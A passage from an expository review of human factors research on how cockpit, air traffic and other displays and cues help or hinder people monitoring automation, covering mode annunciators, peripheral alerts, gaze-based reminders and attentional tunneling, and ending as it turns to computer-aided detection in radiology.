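In 1995 Wickens and Melody Carswell set out the proximity compatibility principle: if a person must combine two pieces of information to do a task, the display should present them close together or link them visually. This closeness can interfere when the person needs to attend to only one of them. The problem described earlier with putting a map over a landscape is an example of this interference.

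The first part applies strongly to a mode label and the reading it governs, because neither is much use for checking the automation without the other. The designer can bring them together to different degrees.

The simplest change is to show each mode beside the value it controls. Putting SPD beside the airspeed instead of at the top of the screen saves the pilot a short eye movement. The pilot can also get part of the label's meaning from its position. If the active speed mode always appears beside the airspeed, whether the autothrottle or the autopilot is controlling speed, the pilot no longer has to search two columns for it.

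A shared colour or border can link two items on a display without moving either. A green border around the airspeed could show the pilot that the automation is controlling it, without the pilot having to read any text. The border wouldn't show how the automation is controlling the speed, so a pilot who needs to know that would still have to read the label.

In full integration, a computer combines several values into one graphic. For example, it can use the aircraft's altitude, speed and current mode to draw a line showing the path the aircraft will follow, so the pilot no longer has to work out what the mode will do. But an error in any of those values can put the line in the wrong place, and the pilot can't tell from the line which value is wrong.

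In SEEV terms, placing a mode label beside the data it controls reduces effort only slightly when both are already on one screen. It may help more through expectancy. A mode label rarely changes, so pilots seldom look at it for its own sake, but a label beside an instrument they check often is in view each time they check it. In the 747 experiment, pilots on approach spent 9% of their time looking at the airspeed, 7% at the altitude and 2% at the annunciator. They spent only 1% looking at the heading, so a roll mode displayed there might be in view less often than it is now.

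### Green borders around the readings

Li and colleagues tested the border idea with 20 people with 40 to 11,000 hours of flying experience. They recorded a simulated 777 approach to London Gatwick and made a second copy of the video with green borders around the airspeed, altitude or heading, timed to match the mode changes. Both versions showed the annunciator. Participants watched both videos and called out every 10-knot change in airspeed, every 100-foot change in altitude and every change on the annunciator.

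Participants called out an average of 4.8 mode changes with the borders and 3.5 without them. The published sequence contains six label changes, so these averages are 80% and 58% if each change counted once. Participants also rated the task's mental demand lower with the borders (51 out of 100, compared with 58) and their own performance higher (77, compared with 61). Their ratings of physical demand and frustration did not differ reliably.

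With the borders, the average fixation fell from 0.46 to 0.39 seconds, and the average number of fixations rose from 74 to 82. Li and colleagues take the extra fixations as a sign of better-distributed attention, but participants could have made more fixations because each one was shorter. Multiplying the averages gives about 34 seconds of looking without the borders and 32 seconds with them, so these figures are not evidence that participants looked at the display more. Their pupils were smaller with the borders, which is consistent with lower workload.

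Maps of where participants looked are more informative. Their gaze spread widely around the annunciator on the standard display but concentrated on the bordered readings when borders were added. Participants therefore seem to have used the borders in place of the text, at least in part. This is a reasonable way to save effort when the two always agree, as they did in the videos.

The experiment can't show whether the borders helped because of where they were or because they stood out. They put mode information beside the data, but they were also coloured, larger than the text, and understandable without reading. They also had more time to attract attention than the standard highlighting, which disappears after ten seconds. The experiment could have separated these effects by also testing a text label in the same position without a border, to measure the effect of placement, and a large green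 border around the existing annunciator, to measure the effect of appearance.

The task also made the borders easier to notice. Participants had to keep reading the airspeed and altitude, where many of the borders appeared, and had been told to watch for mode changes. An airline pilot on a routine flight has less reason to expect a mode change.

Li and colleagues describe the extra callouts as better situation awareness, but they asked participants to notice that the text had changed, not to explain what the new mode would do. The result is therefore good evidence that borders help people notice mode changes they are looking for, but little evidence that borders would have helped the pilots who looked at VNAV ALT and did nothing. A border around the altitude would have correctly shown those pilots that the autopilot was controlling it, but would not have warned them that the aircraft was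 going to stay at that altitude.

### Drawing the vertical path

A vertical situation display shows the flight from the side, with the aircraft, its altitude and the path ahead. Pilots have long had a map that shows their route from above, but they had to work out the vertical path from numbers and mode labels.

In *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display*, Vakil (1996) examined incident reports and autopilot designs and concluded that pilots received too little feedback about vertical control. He built a display that showed the current vertical mode, the modes that would follow and the consequences of each change. Airline pilots then flew a desktop simulator through scenarios based on known types of mode confusion. In one, strong winds made the autopilot switch from following a planned path to holding a speed. In another, the aircraft began to climb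 unexpectedly during an approach because it was flying too fast for its flaps.

With the new display, the pilots did reliably better in some scenarios, and ratings of how well they understood the events also improved. The display did not worsen performance in any scenario, but it brought no measurable benefit where another instrument already showed the relevant information explicitly.

This suggests that the display helped mainly by giving pilots information they would otherwise have had to work out. If having everything in one picture had been enough, the display should also have helped when the same information was available elsewhere. However, the pilots had a modest set of instruments to watch in the simulator, and having information in one place might help more in a full cockpit.

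Vertical situation displays are now common on advanced airliners, but they can show different things. Suppose the aircraft is in VNAV ALT and approaching the point where it should descend. A line showing the programmed route will slope downward, even though the aircraft is not going to follow it. A line showing what the current mode will do will stay level, and only this line reveals the problem before the aircraft passes the descent point. A pilot who mistakes the programmed route for a prediction could become more confident that all is well.

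Mumaw and colleagues interviewed ten highly experienced pilots and found that skilled pilots monitor by comparing readings with values they already expect. Before a descent, for example, they work out the last point at which the aircraft could start down and still meet an altitude limit. Mumaw and colleagues think integrated displays are a step in the right direction, but they think skilled pilots also build an understanding of the flight that is separate from anything on the screen. If a pilot's expectation comes entirely from the path drawn on the display, comparing it with that path won't reveal an error in the path.

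### A diagram that shows the conflict

Air traffic controllers have a similar problem when they judge whether two aircraft will come too close. They can estimate this from the positions, directions and speeds on the radar, or a computer can draw the answer. In *Augmented Visual Feedback*, Eisma, Borst and colleagues (2020) tested one such graphic, the solution space diagram, with 24 engineering students in groups of 13 and 11.

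The students viewed still pictures of two aircraft on converging tracks for ten seconds each and pressed a key if they thought the aircraft would collide. A line in front of each aircraft showed its direction and speed. For one group, most pictures also had a diagram around one of the aircraft, with a red area marking the combinations of direction and speed that would lead to a conflict. If the tip of that aircraft's line was inside the red area, the aircraft were in conflict. The diagram was always correct.

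| Measure | Without the diagram | With the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 79.1% | 93.4% |
| Time to detect a conflict | 4.6 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| False alarms | 17.5% | 14.6% |
| Rated difficulty, from 0 to 10 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| Looking time on the aircraft that could have the diagram | 29.4% | 57.1% |
| Looking time on the other aircraft | 25.3% | 13.2% |
| Looking time along the two flight paths | 17.3% | 9.5% |

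All these differences were statistically reliable except the one in false alarms. Most false alarms with the diagram came from misunderstanding it. In six of the 18 pictures without a conflict, the aircraft's line passed through the red area but its tip lay safely beyond it. Between 27% and 36% of the students pressed the key for these pictures. The published figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 6% for the other twelve. Combining the information removed the need to estimate two flight paths, but the students still had to interpret the diagram, and a few minutes of instruction was not enough for some of them.

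The diagram roughly halved the share of time the students spent looking at the other aircraft. Eisma and colleagues warn that people who look less at the aircraft themselves might miss a collision if the diagram were wrong. However, the gaze figures don't show how much the students checked before deciding. Each picture stayed on the screen for the full ten seconds, and students with the diagram detected conflicts after about 2.5 seconds, so much of the recorded looking could have come after they had decided.

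Eisma and colleagues showed both groups eight pictures without the diagram, to see how students who had been using it would manage without it. These students might struggle, since research on learning movements shows that people who practise with continuous feedback can do worse once it is gone. But Eisma and colleagues did not analyse these pictures in detail because they considered the sample too small, so the experiment does not firmly establish whether students came to depend on the diagram.

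The order of those pictures would have made an answer difficult anyway, because the first four all contained conflicts and the last four contained none. A student who became less willing to press the key would have seemed worse at the task in the first four and better in the last four, without any change in skill. Removing the diagram is also a gentler test than making it wrong, because people can see that it is missing and know they must use the raw data.

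### Whether integration restores checking

Pilots and controllers tend to neglect different things. The 747 pilots watched the speed and altitude readings but neglected the automation's status, so putting the status beside those readings could help them without changing much about where they look. In the Free Flight experiment, the controllers who missed the conflict had neglected the raw radar data. A graphic that gives controllers the answer may leave them even less reason to look at the radar.

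Aviation professionals in Sarter's focus groups worried about the same effect in modern cockpits, which put information from many older instruments onto a few screens. One recalled the constant activity of pilots in an old DC-9 and said that in an Airbus A320, monitoring "becomes a stare and not a scan". This is one person's impression, and pilots with good displays may look around less because they have less need to. But the impression fits the gaze results from the conflict diagram.

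Even when integration keeps people looking at raw data, it may not show them what they need to find a failure. Suppose the autothrottle is supposed to hold 140 knots, but a fault lets the speed fall to 125 while the mode label still reads SPD. A green border driven by the same mode information would stay on around the falling speed. A pilot might even find it reassuring, although no experiment described here tested that. A marker at 140 on the airspeed scale would be more useful, because the pilot could see the gap between the target and actual speeds at a glance. But if the automation had chosen the wrong target, the marker and the actual speed would match, and the pilot would need another source to find the error.

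## Making changes in an indicator conspicuous

A designer can leave an indicator where it is and have it flash, move or change colour when there is something new to read. These cues usually make people look at the indicator sooner. They don't always improve monitoring, and in one experiment people scored worse with the cue they followed more often.

### What people detect from the corner of the eye

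Peripheral vision begins about 5 degrees from the point where the eyes are directed. Cones, the cells in the eye that distinguish colours, become sparser away from the centre of vision, so people judge colour less well there. A designer can use five properties to attract the eyes:

- Onset is the sudden appearance of something new, such as a box around a label. It usually changes the brightness of that part of the display, which peripheral vision detects easily.
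- Motion is easier to detect in peripheral vision than colour or shape. In a 2025 experiment, *How eccentricity modulates attention capture by direct face/gaze and sudden onset motion*, the benefit of sudden motion grew with eccentricity and was absent near the centre of vision.
- Flicker repeats a change in brightness, so a person who misses the first flash has another chance to notice it.
- Size matters because peripheral vision is coarse. A blinking word changes only a small patch of the screen, whereas a pulsing frame around a whole label changes a larger one.
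- Colour contrast helps people find an item while they are scanning the screen, but it is less dependable than motion at drawing their eyes from far away.

*Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* (Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues, 2014) cites a French standard that sets the comfortable range for seeing colour at 15 degrees and the limit for perceiving red and green correctly at 30. For a controller sitting 70 centimetres from a radar screen, the comfortable range is a circle with a radius of about 19 centimetres, which leaves out much of a large screen. People perceive green very badly at 30 degrees, but they can still distinguish yellow well in peripheral vision.

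Researchers disagree about whether a change of colour attracts attention if the brightness stays the same. *Dimensionally Specific Capture of Attention* describes experiments in which changes in brightness reliably drew attention but changes in colour alone did not, and others in which colour changes did. A designer can avoid the problem by changing both, so that an indicator turning from green to amber also becomes brighter.

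### Marking a change or standing out all the time

An indicator can be large and bright all the time, or it can stand out only when it changes. An indicator that is always prominent may lead a supervisor to make more routine checks, which could help them catch a failure that triggers no signal. But it also draws attention away from other displays when it shows nothing new. A change cue takes almost no attention until something happens, but it can mark only the changes that the system detects.

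On Boeing airliners, a green box appears briefly around the label of a new autopilot mode to signal the change. Pilots in the 747 experiment often had not looked before the box disappeared, and after that nothing marked the label as new.

One remedy is to follow a brief movement with a steady mark that stays until the pilot has looked. The movement would draw the pilot's eyes, and the mark would help a pilot who looked late. The green borders that researchers added to a 777's flight data worked partly this way, since each appeared suddenly and then stayed on.

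The same distinction applies to lights that show the status of a car's automation. Suppose a strip along the base of the windshield glows blue while the car is driving itself and turns amber when the driver must take over. The steady glow shows the current state, and the switch to amber is the change cue. A driver watching a film may miss the switch if the two colours are equally bright, so a pulse or a movement along the strip would be safer.

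Designers can also use peripheral vision to show a continuously changing value. *Peripheral Airspeed Indication for Manual Approach* (Caron, van Paassen and colleagues, 2025) studies a way to show airspeed to pilots flying an approach by hand. These pilots currently have to switch between the outside view and their instruments.

Cues can lose some of their effect when repeated. In the simulated air traffic task, Li and colleagues found that continuous warnings made people less aware of the warnings but improved their projection (anticipating what will happen next).

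### Two more conspicuous mode displays

Nikolic and Sarter (2001), in *Peripheral visual feedback*, tested cues meant to help pilots notice changes in autopilot mode. Instructor pilots flew a desktop simulator of a modern airliner and had to detect uncommanded mode changes, which the automation makes without the pilot's instruction. One group had the usual text annunciator, another had a more conspicuous version of it, and a third had an ambient strip across the bottom of both monitors.

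The pilots' other work ranged from almost nothing, while the autopilot flew, to managing the automation, the hardest condition. Some mode changes happened alone, and others coincided with an event such as the appearance of another aircraft. Pilots with either of the new displays detected more mode changes and responded faster than pilots with the usual annunciator. The new displays did not interfere with other visual tasks any more than the usual one did.

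The more conspicuous annunciator nearly provides the comparison missing from the green-border experiment, because it changed how the mode display looked without moving it next to the data. Pilots still detected more changes, so a display doesn't have to be beside the data to produce a benefit, though placing it there might add to the benefit.

Sarter, in *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, relates this work to criteria that the engineer David Woods proposed in 1995. A good cue should be noticeable during other work, carry some information about what has happened, and let people judge its importance without giving it their full attention. Both new displays used different colours for two kinds of mode change. These pilots mistook one kind for the other only once in the 576 changes they were shown.

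Sarter adds that pilots with the peripheral displays still missed a considerable number of changes, so that figure shows only that they could tell the colours apart, not that they caught 575 of them. Recognising one of two colours is much easier than understanding what a mode such as VNAV ALT will do to the flight.

In a companion experiment in 1999, Sklar and Sarter used small vibrating devices on the wrist instead. Pilots detected nearly every mode change, even when they were busy managing the automation, and confused the two kinds of change in 7 of 168 cases. Pilots can feel vibration wherever they are looking, which may explain its advantage under a heavy workload. Stress and difficult tasks can shrink the area in which people notice visual events, although Sarter cites evidence that this affects people less if they have long practice at watching several displays, as pilots do.

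Detecting mode changes was one of the pilots' assigned tasks in both experiments, so they had reason to expect them. The results are good evidence that conspicuous cues work for a pilot who is watching for changes, but an airline pilot who hasn't seen an unexpected change for months could well miss more of them.

### Why pilots miss the green box

Sarter attributes some of the remaining misses to the cue's surroundings. In a follow-up study with Orr and Nikolic, people detected significantly fewer onsets when the background was moving and contained objects of a similar colour. Most modern flight displays have this kind of background, with moving scales, changing numbers and several items in the same few colours.

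In a 2004 experiment, Nikolic, Orr and Sarter simulated changes on a flight mode annunciator and varied the clutter, the layout and how much the change stood out. People missed more changes when nearby items had a similar colour or were moving, and when the change was farther from where they were looking. A green box is therefore a poor cue on a display that already has a lot of green, especially since people see green poorly in peripheral vision.

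Salience depends on context because it measures how different an item is from its surroundings. For any one property, such as brightness, a simple version of the idea is:

contrast = |x − m| / s

Here x is the item's brightness, m is the average brightness around it, and s is the amount by which the surroundings usually vary. Suppose a new box is 30 units brighter than its background. If the surroundings vary by 5 units, the contrast is 6, and the box is obvious. If other items keep appearing and disappearing, so that the surroundings vary by 20 units, the contrast is only 1.5. The designer could restore the contrast by making the box brighter or by making the surroundings vary less.

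The MIDAS scale can't represent this effect, because it gives repeated flashing the same score whether the rest of the panel is still or full of other flashing items. In N-SEEV, Wickens and colleagues instead base salience largely on the contrast between an item and its background, and adjust it for sudden changes.

N-SEEV's output correlated above .95 with the 2004 results for both miss rates and noticing times. However, the researchers had run the model repeatedly to find the settings that best fitted these data. The correlations therefore show that the model can reproduce the effects of clutter, layout and salience, but not that a designer could use it to predict those effects for a new display.

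How conspicuous a cue is depends on what surrounds it, so a designer can't judge it on a blank screen. A moving cue may work well on a panel of still text and poorly on a radar display where everything moves. The safest choice is usually a property that nothing else nearby has, but it will lose its advantage if designers also use it for neighbouring indicators.

### Five alerts on a radar screen

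Imbert and colleagues compared five types of alert in a simulated air traffic task. Their 30 participants worked for the French civil aviation research centre; most were engineers, and five were controllers. Each participant entered instructions to guide one aircraft along a route and clicked on any other aircraft that showed an alert. The alerts appeared more than 15 degrees from the guided aircraft, and each participant received 40 of them in about 20 minutes.

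French controllers already used two of the five designs, both of which used red or orange text. The other three were prototypes with much larger or more animated cues.

| Alert | What happens on the screen | Missed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady text | A coloured word appears in the aircraft's label | 20 |
| Blinking text | A coloured word appears for 0.8 seconds and vanishes for 0.2, repeatedly | 21 |
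| Animated box | Four yellow chevrons around the label move outward and back once a second | 0 |
| Halo | Circles start around the guided aircraft and close in on the other one | 0 |
| Shadow mask | The rest of the radar picture darkens and the aircraft with the alert vibrates | 0 |

On average, people took more than twice as long to respond to the text alerts as to the animated designs, a difference of about three seconds. Eye recordings showed that much of this delay came before they first looked at the aircraft. The time they then spent looking at the alert did not differ reliably between designs, which suggests that the animated designs made the alerts easier to find but not quicker to understand.

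Blinking did not reduce misses, although controllers used the blinking text for their more urgent alerts. Only one small word in the label blinked. The chevrons surrounded the whole label and moved by about 1.2 degrees, changing speed so that they seemed to pop outward. They were also yellow, which people see better than red in their peripheral vision. Because the designs differed in size, colour and movement, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

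People took longer to respond to alerts more than 23 degrees away, and the increase was about the same for every design. They did not miss more of the distant alerts, with 23 of the 41 misses in the nearer half of the range and 18 in the farther half. All the alerts were well into peripheral vision, so the experiment provides little evidence about alerts close to the main task.

The halo and the shadow mask also reduced accuracy at guiding the aircraft, while the animated box did not reduce it compared with the text alerts. Participants called the shadow mask extremely intrusive and found it hard to resume their work afterwards. Imbert and colleagues recommend the animated box for most urgent alerts and the two more intrusive designs only for extreme emergencies.

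Even with the animated box, people would probably miss more alerts in real work than in the experiment, where participants missed none of 240. The participants were told to put the alerts ahead of the guiding task, and an alert came about every 30 seconds, so they expected alerts and treated them as important. Under the SEEV model, both would increase detection whatever the design.

### A moving bubble and ambient lights

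The alerts on the radar screen appeared after an event had happened. A system can also predict where an event will happen and direct people's eyes there beforehand. Gasse, Lingler and colleagues (2025) tried this with Senders' six-dial task in *Evaluating Attention Management Systems for Dynamic Monitoring Tasks*.

The system suggested looking at a dial when its pointer was close to the line and moving toward it. In one version, a green circle called the gaze bubble travelled from the centre of one dial to the centre of another. The other version used ambient cues, which were red-orange lights fixed beside the dials. Several lights could come on at once, but the bubble could indicate only one dial at a time, so it followed a fixed order of priority when more than one pointer was near its line.

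Fifteen people, with an average age of about 25, each completed 24 runs of 90 seconds. They did four runs with each cue, and four without any, in both the easiest and the hardest layout from the 2018 dial experiment by Eisma and colleagues. They gained a point for each correct key press and lost one for each incorrect press. The statistical models give these averages:

| Cue | Score, easy layout | Score, hard layout | Suggestions followed, easy layout | Suggestions followed, hard layout |
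|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 50.0 | – | – |
| Ambient cues | 52.8 | 51.8 | 54.9% | 52.5% |
| Gaze bubble | 48.2 | 47.0 | 62.8% | 55.1% |

Across both layouts, people followed 59% of the bubble's suggestions and 54% of those from the ambient cues. Yet the bubble lowered their scores by about 4 points, or 8%, compared with no cue. The ambient cues raised the average score by 0.8 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 3, so these lights are unlikely to have a large benefit in this task.

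Gasse and colleagues also suggest that the cues protected people from the effect of the harder layout, because scores fell reliably between layouts only without a cue. The evidence for this is weak, since the drop was about 2 points smaller with either cue than without one, and the standard error of that difference was also about 2 points.

A cue can make people look at the suggested dials more often without improving their performance, because each extra look replaces a look at another dial. Suppose a cue leads a person to look at the suggested dials ten more times and catch three crossings they would have missed. If they would have caught four crossings by looking at other dials those ten times, they catch one fewer overall. A cue improves performance only when its suggestions are better than the person's own choices, and people in this task had already learned something about which dials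 moved fast.

Timing also matters because participants earn nothing for looking after the pointer has crossed the line, and they waste a look if the pointer turns back before reaching it. Participants complained about inaccurate suggestions and said they would prefer fewer, better ones. Six found the bubble too fast, and some of them also found it distracting and hard to ignore when it was wrong. Seven called the ambient cues helpful, though their scores had not reliably improved.

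Gasse and colleagues mainly blame the simple rule behind the suggestions, which did not account for where the person was looking or how long it would take to reach another dial. This could explain why neither cue helped, but it explains less convincingly why the bubble did harm, because both cues used nearly the same rule. The harm may have come from the bubble's movement, its position on the dials or its limit of one suggestion, but the experiment did not vary these separately.

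The score combines correct and incorrect presses, so the bubble may have made people miss crossings, press too soon, or both. The 59% rate at which people followed the bubble has no baseline. People would sometimes have looked at a suggested dial without any cue, so the bubble may not have caused all of those looks. A better measure would compare the rate with how often people looked at the same dials, at the same moments, in the runs without cues.

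### Reminders based on where a person has looked

An eye tracker lets a system withhold a cue when the person is already looking at the right place. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes such a system, built for a simulated military mission. The 25 participants, mostly students with military training, protected a convoy by supervising three drones on several large screens. If a participant did not look at the relevant area within three seconds of an important event, the system showed a warning message, a colour change or a blinking box.

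Participants did better with the reminders than without them (p = .013) on a score that combined the convoy's remaining health, the time taken and the reporting of late strikes. But the benefit appeared only in those who did the run without reminders first. The others did about equally well in both runs.

Practice could produce this pattern even if the reminders helped everyone equally. Suppose the reminders add c points and practice adds p points to the second run. People who get the reminders second will score c + p points higher with them than without them, while people who get them first will score c − p points higher. If c and p are equal, people who get the reminders first will show no difference between runs. Averaging the two groups cancels the practice effect and leaves c, so the overall result is reasonable evidence that the reminders helped. The averaging would not work if people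 who got the reminders first learned habits from them that carried over to the second run.

Participants performed better with the reminders, but they did not spend measurably more time looking at the message area. They spent less time looking at the bar that showed the convoy's health, a median of 13 seconds instead of 19. Jei and colleagues suggest that participants had less reason to worry about the convoy because it was taking less damage. That is plausible, but the researchers made 16 comparisons of eye movements, and about one would be expected to reach significance by chance.

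In the interviews, 88% of participants said they had not noticed the reminders. They may not have seen them, or they may have seen them and taken them for an ordinary part of the display. The second explanation seems more likely for a warning message or a blinking red box. It would also explain how the reminders could help without annoying anyone.

A gaze-based reminder that triggers only when someone hasn't looked at an indicator can't help a person who looks without noticing. The 747 pilots who looked at a wrong mode label almost never said it was wrong, but the reminder would have counted each look as a successful check.

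These reminders also depend on the system detecting that something has happened. In *Developing a Feedback System to Augment Monitoring Performance of Aircraft Pilots*, Fortmann, Suck and colleagues describe a system that instead prompts pilots to check any display they have neglected for too long, so it could help them find a failure that the automation has missed. In an earlier study by Fortmann and others, ambient feedback of this kind seemed to improve monitoring by people supervising several firefighting drones.

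The cockpit system counts a look of at least 200 milliseconds as a check. It then gives each display a score for how much it needs attention:

need for attention = relevance × (1 − attendedness)

Relevance runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the phase of flight. Attendedness is meant to be 1 just after the pilot looks and to fall to 0 once the pilot has gone the longest acceptable time without looking. One pilot supplied the relevance values and time limits, and Fortmann and colleagues acknowledge that one person's judgement isn't reliable enough. The system shows the most urgent need on a tablet in the middle of the cockpit, in colours from green to red.

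On approach, the primary flight display has a relevance of 1.0 and a limit of 30 seconds, so its score reaches 0.5 if the pilot doesn't look at it for 15 seconds. The display that shows engine data and system faults has a relevance of 0.2 in cruise and a limit of ten minutes. Its score can't exceed 0.2 even after ten minutes, while the primary flight display reaches that score in cruise after 34 seconds. With one threshold for both, the pilot would either get constant reminders about the flight display or never get one about the fault display. The multiplied version of SEEV has a similar weakness.

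The system also treats each display as a single source. A glance at the airspeed therefore resets the timer for the mode label too, so the system would have counted the 747 pilots as attentive. To remind them about the label, it would need a separate timer for the annunciator and an eye tracker accurate enough to distinguish glances at the annunciator from glances at the readings just below it.

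## When a display or cue draws attention from other events

A cue that makes people look at an indicator also draws their attention away from something else. They miss almost nothing if they look back straight away, but if they keep looking at the indicator, or stop checking because they think they have seen enough, they can miss an event more serious than the one the cue marked.

### A glance, a long stay and a search that stops

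The smallest distraction is an involuntary glance. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, draws on John Jonides's 1981 work to explain that a bright or sudden cue at the edge of vision can draw the eyes and head automatically. The person can look away after one fixation.

Attentional tunneling does more harm than a brief distraction because the person's attention stays on one thing. In *Attentional Tunneling and Task Management*, Wickens (2005) reviews evidence that it happens when people use head-up displays or compelling 3-D displays, manage a fault, or become complacent about automation.

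A cue can also lead people to end a search too early. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, a 2026 article on breast imaging, gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system marks a suspicious lesion in the left breast, where an earlier ultrasound had also found one. The radiologist agrees, stops searching and misses a cluster of suspicious calcium deposits in the right breast. The miss occurs because the radiologist sees no reason to keep looking after confirming the mark, not because they look at the mark for too long.

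The earlier simplified calculation of noticing gives a rough idea of how much these effects differ. Suppose an event elsewhere stays visible for 7.5 seconds, or 15 fixations. Each fixation has a 10% chance of landing on it, and everyone who looks at it notices it. Without a cue, people miss the event 21% of the time. A glance at a cue takes one fixation and raises the miss rate to 23%. Looking at the cue for five seconds takes ten fixations and raises it to 59%. Someone who has already stopped searching always misses the event.

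Making an indicator flash or move will mostly cause glances, because people have little to do once they have read a mode label or a warning light. A glance can lead to tunneling if the alert starts a diagnosis, since Wickens lists managing a fault as one of the conditions for it. People are more likely to stop a search early when the cue marks a place in what they are searching, such as a radar picture or an X-ray.

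### Synthetic vision and the highway in the sky

A synthetic-vision display shows the pilot a computer-drawn picture of the terrain ahead. Designers often add a "highway in the sky", or tunnel, which is a series of boxes that the pilot flies through. The picture resembles the view through the windshield, but it may not include another aircraft or a vehicle on the runway.

In 2009 Wickens and Alexander reported on NASA and University of Illinois simulator studies of these displays. Pilots missed unexpected events in their path often enough to cause concern, and they missed more when a compelling 3-D display in the cockpit drew their attention. Similarly, in the pooled flight data, pilots with a highway display missed more of the first unexpected events outside the cockpit.

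These misses are easier to explain than those with a head-up display because a highway display on the panel keeps the pilot's eyes inside the cockpit. SEEV would therefore predict more missed events outside even if pilots noticed everything they looked at. Whether the pilot's attention to the panel counts as tunneling depends on how long the pilot should have spent looking at it. Moray raised the same difficulty about complacency.

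The terrain picture can also make changes on the display harder to notice. In *Now you see it, now you don't* (2018), pilots typically took seven seconds longer to detect changes on a synthetic-vision display and made more errors, probably because the background was complicated. An automated indicator drawn over the terrain may therefore be in a place where pilots look often but notice less.

### A storm on the map

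If a highway display holds pilots' attention, they should be slower to turn to another task. Iani and Wickens, in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), tested this with 40 pilots in a simulator. All had a synthetic-vision display. Half followed a tunnel, and half followed written heading and altitude commands on a panel just below the terrain picture.

Each pilot flew three eight-minute approaches. Four minutes into the third, a storm on a small map in the corner of the display changed direction. About 45 seconds later, the pilot had to choose between a short route to the runway and a longer one that avoided the weather. For half of the pilots, the storm was severe and the change made the short route less safe. For the others, it was moderate and would not cross their path. Half of the pilots also heard a call from air traffic control about the storm.

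After the flight, 60% of the pilots with the tunnel said they had noticed the change, compared with 20% of those without it. Attentional tunneling would have produced the opposite result. Iani and Wickens suggest that the tunnel made flying easier and left pilots with more attention for the map. Pilots with the tunnel did fly more accurately, straying from the path by an average of 15 metres, compared with 203 metres for the others.

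An easier task may free people to look around, but it can also leave them less engaged. Kennedy (2021), in *Predicting Inattentional Blindness with Pupillary Response in a Simulated Flight Task*, analysed an experiment in which 60 people landed a simulated aircraft and a truck appeared on the runway. People with full automation reported the lowest workload, but those with partial automation were the least likely to miss the truck. People with full automation were not reliably better at noticing it than those flying by hand.

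Iani and Wickens point to two differences between their study and those that found tunneling. Watching the weather was part of their pilots' job, whereas the missed events in other studies were true surprises. The storm also appeared on a cockpit display, so a pilot following the tunnel could check it with a short eye movement. Their result suggests that a compelling display doesn't necessarily make pilots neglect the instruments beside it, but it doesn't contradict the evidence on events outside the cockpit.

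The experiment provides less evidence about delay, because Iani and Wickens did not time how soon pilots turned to the storm. They compared how far pilots strayed from the path just before and just after the storm changed direction. With the tunnel, pilots' errors grew when the storm was severe, which Iani and Wickens interpret as a quick switch to the new task. But the storm moved too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened, so it isn't clear what pilots were reacting to in the ten seconds after it. Iani and Wickens also expressed the errors as percentages of very different starting values, so an extra 15 metres would double the average error with the tunnel but add only 7% to the average error without it.

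The spoken call seemed to help. Among pilots with the tunnel, 80% of those who heard the call reported noticing the change, compared with 40% of those who had only the map. Among pilots without the tunnel, 40% of those who heard the call reported noticing the change, and none of those who had only the map did. These counts left out pilots who said they had noticed only after the call, so it is unclear how the call could have raised them. Pilots who had heard about the storm may have misremembered when they first noticed it.

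Their choice of route is better evidence. When the storm was severe, eight of the ten pilots who heard the call changed to the longer route, compared with four of the ten who didn't hear it. But in that condition the controller also told them to take the other approach, so some may have just been following the instruction.

The call did not make pilots fly less accurately. However, in a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe found that auditory alerts drew attention quickly but made people perform worse on their other tasks. A stronger cue can therefore draw attention away from an engaging display, but it sometimes worsens performance on other tasks.

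### Cues that point to the less important target

In the late 1990s Michelle Yeh, Wickens and colleagues began studying a more serious problem, that a cue to one thing can make people miss something more important. Their participants searched simulated terrain for military targets while a helmet-mounted display cued some of the expected ones. Occasionally the scene also contained a nuclear weapon, which had higher priority but never had a cue. The cues helped people find the expected targets but drew their attention away from the weapon.

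In *Display signaling in augmented reality*, Yeh and Wickens (2001) had 16 military personnel fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and look for camouflaged targets, with cues that were correct either every time or 75% of the time. Cueing again helped participants find expected targets but made them worse at finding unexpected ones. Both effects were smaller with the 75% cues. Warden adds that when a cue marked the wrong object, participants accepted it as the target about 40% of the time.

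Yeh (2000) reports in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* that people were more likely to detect an unexpected target that appeared along with a cued object if the cues were only partly reliable. They may have searched more of the scene because they could not rely on the cue to show the target's position. A cue that is sometimes wrong thus seems to help people avoid missing unexpected targets while causing another kind of error.

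The researchers attribute the missed weapon to tunneling, but ending the search early would have produced the same detection scores. After finding the cued tank, a participant could have kept staring at it, or could have reported it and moved on to the next part of the terrain. These explanations call for different remedies, because removing the cue after the first look could help only participants who keep staring.

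In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) compared cues laid over the scene, which add clutter, with cues on a handheld display, which people have to look away to see. Across the experiments, cues on the helmet display helped people more than similar cues lower down. The overlaid symbols made small uncued targets harder to detect, but this drawback was smaller than the benefit.

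The effect was much weaker in Warden's three newer experiments. People searched for an everyday object, which usually had a cue, and an explosive device, which never did. The scenes appeared on a very wide monitor, in an augmented-reality headset, or in virtual reality while participants moved along a path. In each experiment, people missed the explosive slightly more often when the everyday object had a cue, but the difference was not statistically reliable, even when Warden combined the data from about 120 people. The margin of error ran from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more, so the cue could still increase errors enough to matter in practice.

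People were also more likely to notice the explosive in Warden's task than they would be to notice most unexpected events. Participants knew that it might appear and that it took priority. In the first experiment, it appeared in one trial out of six, always within seven inches of the everyday object on a 49-inch screen. Following the cue therefore brought people's eyes closer to the explosive, whereas a cue on one side of a cockpit could draw a pilot's eyes away from an event on the other side.

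### Computer marks on medical images

Radiologists have worked with such cues for decades. Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a scan for the radiologist to inspect. This help is needed because scan readers miss 20 to 40% of breast cancers at the first screening, according to an estimate cited in *The message matters*, a 2024 paper on how computer recommendations affect detection.

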